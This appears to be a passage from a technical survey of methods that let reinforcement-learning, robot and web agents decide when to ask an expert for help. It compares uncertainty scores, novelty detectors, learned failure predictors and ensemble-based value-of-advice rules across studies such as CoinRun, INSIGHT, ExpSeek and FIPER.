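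Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied whether an agent asks for help in time. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent tended to ignore the coin and run to the right-hand wall. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, chose its next action.

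Trinh and colleagues tested five triggers for asking for help on 1,000 levels: the highest action probability, the highest logit, the probability of the chosen action, the logit of the chosen action, and the entropy. They compared the triggers at equal rates of asking for help. All five did better than no help, and none was significantly better than the others. But an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than all five.

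Timing explains much of this. The agent made most of its requests when it reached the far wall, after it had passed the coin, whereas random requests also came early enough to be useful. The scores also responded little to the change in the game. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the scores in the original game, and each threshold flagged nearly the same share of steps in the altered game. For example, a threshold that would flag 20% of the original steps flagged about 20% of the new ones, so on average the scores indicated no more uncertainty with the coin in the wrong place.

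They then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the novelty score. It barely beat the action probabilities when applied to the raw screen. With the agent's internal features as input, it did about as well as asking at random, but its requests showed no connection with the appearance of the coin.

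To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the altered game to decide when the agent should get help. The controller that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal features, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, because the second controller may have missed a faint trace of the coin. But if the network does not represent the coin, no score calculated from its outputs or internal features can reveal that the coin has moved. An ensemble would probably not help either, since every network trained on the original levels could ignore the coin without losing reward.

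### Nineteen environments

Results from one game are not enough to show which detector is best. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each environment, an agent that had mastered a set of training tasks faced changed tasks and could hand control to an expert. The score was the reward minus a penalty for each step under expert control, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

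Each method needs a threshold, but the agent cannot practise with the expert in advance. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the interaction on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real agent as the expert, and kept the threshold that worked best.

Scores based on action probabilities or logits significantly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly video games and robot tasks. In the CoinRun study, by contrast, Deep SVDD on internal features performed better. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the simple scores are often enough when a change affects the agent's behaviour more than the environment's appearance. Asking at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. No method ranked first in more than three environments, but this somewhat overstates the inconsistency, because many of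 the 23 methods were close variants that could split wins between them.

Choosing the threshold by its true test performance barely helped in most environments, so poor thresholds were not the main limit on these methods. Replacing the whole rule with a neural network trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, these networks did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. A single score from the agent therefore seems to leave out much of the information needed to time a request well.

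### Learning to predict failure from token probabilities

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied one such model, π0-FAST, which outputs each short sequence of movements as a string of tokens. For every token, they recorded the entropy, the negative log-likelihood and two other uncertainty estimates calculated from the logits. A small neural network with about 300,000 parameters then predicted from the full sequence of these values whether the robot needed help at that step.

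One of the logit-based estimates aims to capture epistemic uncertainty by treating large logits as evidence of experience. It still comes from a single network, so the estimated uncertainty would be low for an unfamiliar image that happens to produce large logits.

The researchers trained the predictor on steps that a person had labelled by whether the robot's action contributed to the task. They compared it with a fixed threshold on entropy. Conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples, kept the share of missed steps to at most 20%, provided that new data resembled those examples. The robot arm worked in a toy kitchen, first in familiar arrangements and then with objects moved or replaced by new ones.

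In the table, precision is the share of requests for help that were necessary, recall is the share of necessary requests that the monitor made, and F1 combines the two. The reported figures imply that the robot needed help in about 27% of the familiar steps and 43% of the changed ones. These rates determine the approximate results for a monitor that always asks.

| Kitchen | Monitor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
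|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Learned predictor | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Familiar | Entropy threshold | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Familiar | Always asks | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Changed | Learned predictor | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Changed | Entropy threshold | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Changed | Always asks | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the familiar kitchen, the learned predictor was far better than the entropy threshold, whose F1 was barely above that of always asking for help. Karli and colleagues attribute the difference to how uncertainty develops over a sequence of tokens, which is lost in an average. In the changed kitchen, the predictor missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. Its requests were still more precise, but its F1 fell below that of always asking. The entropy threshold's recall also dropped, from 82% to 75%,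 below the intended 80%, because the new data did not resemble the examples used to set the threshold.

Labelling every step is slow, so Karli and colleagues also trained a version using only whether each run succeeded or failed. In successful runs, this version interrupted at 0.8% of steps, compared with 4.7% for the version trained on step labels. In failed runs, however, it first interrupted at step 7.9 on average, compared with step 5.6. Training on run outcomes suits an operator who mainly wants few interruptions.

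Other learned detectors use different inputs. *SAFE* (2025) reports detectors for vision-language-action models that, in simulation, matched or beat the best alternatives, which included average and maximum token entropy. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's planned movements, measuring how large they are and how much each new plan differs from the previous one. On tasks outside its training, it led by 9% in AUC for early detection and raised alarms before a failure was visible. It needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it may miss a robot that moves steadily towards the wrong object.

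### Fitting a threshold for a web agent

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to decide when a language model that searches the web should receive advice. The agents were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. At each step, the method averages the entropy of the tokens the agent has just written. If the average is high, another model writes advice based on a collection of earlier mistakes.

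For the smaller agent, entropy separated correct from incorrect intermediate steps with an AUC of only 0.62, compared with 0.72 for final answers. A web agent often has several reasonable links to try, so its entropy can be high even when nothing is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate, from a step's entropy, the probability that the step is wrong. They used the entropy at which this probability reaches 50% as a threshold, then repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds. An agent gets no advice when the entropy is below this range and always gets advice when it is above, except immediately after earlier advice. Within the range, the chance of advice rises with entropy from 0 to 1.

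| Kind of step | Threshold range, smaller agent | Threshold range, larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.88 to 1.38 |
| Final answer | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.71 to 0.82 |

With an entropy threshold of 0.6, the smaller agent would always receive advice and the larger one never would. Copying a threshold from one to the other would make the trigger useless, even though the two models belong to the same family. Fitting the threshold to each agent solves this problem of scale, but it cannot improve the ranking of steps, so the AUC stays at 0.62 wherever the threshold is set. A predictor like INSIGHT can improve the ranking because it uses more information than a single average.

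Advice raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 32.2% to 41.5% for the smaller agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% for the larger. To see how much the timing of the advice contributed, Zhang and colleagues tested other triggers with the smaller agent on two of the benchmarks.

| Trigger | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: time per question | xbench: accuracy | xbench: time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
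| Advice at every opportunity | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 decides | 39.5% | 371 s | 36.6% | 315 s |
| Entropy | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

Advice at every opportunity was about as accurate as advice triggered by entropy, so the gain came mainly from the advice itself. The entropy trigger cut the time taken by more than half on both benchmarks. The comparison did not include a trigger that fires at random equally often, which is the baseline that action probabilities could not beat in the CoinRun study.

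### What each remedy costs

Some agents predict the whole distribution of possible returns for an action, not just the average, which is the ordinary Q-value. The width of this distribution mostly reflects randomness in the outcomes, which more experience does not remove. If several networks predict different distributions for the same action, their disagreement indicates that the agent lacks knowledge.

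*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this approach to decide when a driving agent should ask an expert. It measures the average distance between the distributions that different heads predict. If one head predicts +1 or −1 with equal probability and another predicts exactly 0, both predictions average 0. An ordinary ensemble would therefore show no disagreement, but the distance between the distributions is 1.

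| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several networks, or several heads on one network | Reliable in the two small environments of Sedlmeier and colleagues | Errors that all the networks share |
| Novelty detector | One extra network, fitted to familiar states | About equal to random asking in CoinRun; lost to action probabilities in 10 of 19 environments | Failures in states that look familiar |
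| Return distributions from several heads | A different kind of value network, plus the heads | Basis of an advice rule for driving | Errors that all the heads share |
| Learned failure predictor | Labelled successes and failures | F1 of 0.78 in a familiar kitchen, 0.53 in a changed one | Failures unlike the labelled ones |

For an agent that already has a value network, adding heads is a reasonable first choice because they share most of the computation. Someone who cannot retrain the agent can still fit a novelty detector or a failure predictor to recorded runs. Either should have access to the raw observations, since the agent's internal features may leave out what has changed. Whichever method is used, asking for help at random at the same rate is a demanding baseline that takes little effort to test.

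### Asking when the choice matters and the agent is ignorant

A request for help is worth most when the agent does not know which action is best and a wrong one would be costly. An ensemble can measure both at once. With K networks, the value of advice is

(1/K) · sum over k of max over a of Qₖ(s, a) − max over a of (1/K) · sum over k of Qₖ(s, a)

The first term is the average return if an adviser could reveal which network is right before the agent acts. The second is the return from the action with the best average. The formula gives these results for the five networks above, with the value of going right set to 0 for simplicity. The last state is another invented case.

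| State | Average spread | Standard deviation of the difference | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, important | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, important | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| Unfamiliar, unimportant (0.05, −0.04, 0.03, −0.05, 0.01) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the unfamiliar, important state, the agent should ask if the penalty for a request is less than 0.42 units of reward. A trigger based on spread alone would also make the agent ask in the familiar state, and a novelty detector would also make it ask where almost no reward is at stake. The formula assumes that at least one of the five networks is roughly correct, so it does not protect against a mistake they all share.

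An agent without an ensemble can use separate thresholds for importance and novelty, and ask for help only when both are exceeded. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule on robots that learn from demonstrations. Its system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the robot's recent observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

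FIPER measures novelty by training a network on familiar data to copy the outputs of a second network with random, fixed weights. The copying error is larger on unfamiliar data, so it serves as the novelty score. FIPER measures action uncertainty by sampling many plans for the same moment and estimating their entropy. It adds up each score over a short period and sets a threshold for each from a few successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

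Römer and colleagues require both conditions because each alone causes false alarms. A robot can often handle a new scene, and it can be briefly undecided between two good ways to grasp an object. Across five simulated and real environments, they report that their method predicts failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. Requiring both conditions can also miss more failures. If each score on its own would catch 90% of failures, requiring both catches between 80% and 90%.

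FIPER's second condition, high action entropy, differs from importance and can even give the opposite result. The CoinRun agent that runs confidently past the coin has low action entropy, so FIPER's rule would not raise an alarm, no matter how unfamiliar the scene was. A rule that combined novelty with a large Q-value spread could raise one, but only if the novelty detector responded to the coin. FIPER measures novelty in the policy's internal features, which may not represent the coin.

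The supervisor also needs a rule for returning control after a request for help. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) triggers help when a learned estimate of the chance of success is too low. One intervention briefly raises the estimate, so the original agent regains control, soon gets into difficulty and needs help again. Setting a higher threshold for returning control than for requesting help would reduce this switching.

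The value of asking for help also depends on who answers. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on records of past missions to ask when it cannot make progress alone and human help is likely to be useful. It addresses the problem that novices, and sometimes experts, give help that makes things worse. In the five-network example, advice is worth 0.42 if the helper always knows the better action, but only 0.11 if the robot follows a helper who is right 70% of the time. If the helper is right less than about 60% of the time, the robot does better on its own.
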